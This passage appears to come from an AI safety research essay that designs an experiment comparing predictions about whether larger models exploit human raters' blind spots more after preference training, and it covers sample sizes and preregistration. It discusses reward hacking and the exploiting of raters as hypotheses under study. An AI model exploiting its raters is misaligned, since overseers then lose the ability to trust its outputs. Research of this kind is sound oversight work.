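| Gradual drift (Christiano) | Rises a little with each size | Rises more slowly | No rise across a wide range of sizes |
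| Capable models exploit raters better (Cotra and Wentworth) | Training adds more to the miss rate at each larger size | Same pattern, perhaps weaker | Training adds the same amount or less in larger models |
| Sudden break (Yudkowsky) | Flat, then a jump | Flat, then a jump | Only a flat line past a point named in advance |
| Checking is easier than producing, and help improves (Leike) | Flat at first, rising later | Flat throughout | An early rise, or a rise despite improving help |
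| Models already know the answers from pretraining | Training adds little, especially in larger models | Little difference from training without help | Larger models repeat more of the raters' shared errors |

Neither side emphasizes the possibility that rater quality matters far more than model size, as it did in the experiments by Wang and by Gao and colleagues. If so, helping raters should lower the miss rate at every model size, and the miss rate should change little as models grow.

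The measurements before preference training matter as much as those after it, because if the miss rate also rises with size in the original models, preference training may not be the cause. Cotra's and Wentworth's argument holds only if preference training raises the miss rate more in larger models.

Detecting growth of that kind requires a large sample. With 390 wrong outputs per condition and independent judgements, researchers could reliably detect a steady rise in the miss rate of about 3 points per model size. To show that the rise is accelerating, they would need the miss rate to increase by about 14 points more between the two largest models than between the two smallest. Detecting a 5-point difference between those increases would take about eight times as many wrong outputs. A small experiment could therefore show whether the miss rate rises without showing whether the rise is accelerating.

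Both sides should agree beforehand on the task, the measure of capability, how to match the amount of training across sizes, and how large a change would count. Wang's results show why, since the apparent effect of model size changed with the threshold. They should also agree on how to interpret a null result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* specified in advance that if a detector failed to recognize fabricated citations, this would show only that the detector had not carried over to a new task, not that the model contained no sign of the fabrication. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered comparison as unresolved and presents a suggestive pattern in the data as a reason for further work, not as a result.

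Anyone who expects a sudden break would also have to name a capability gap by which it should have happened.
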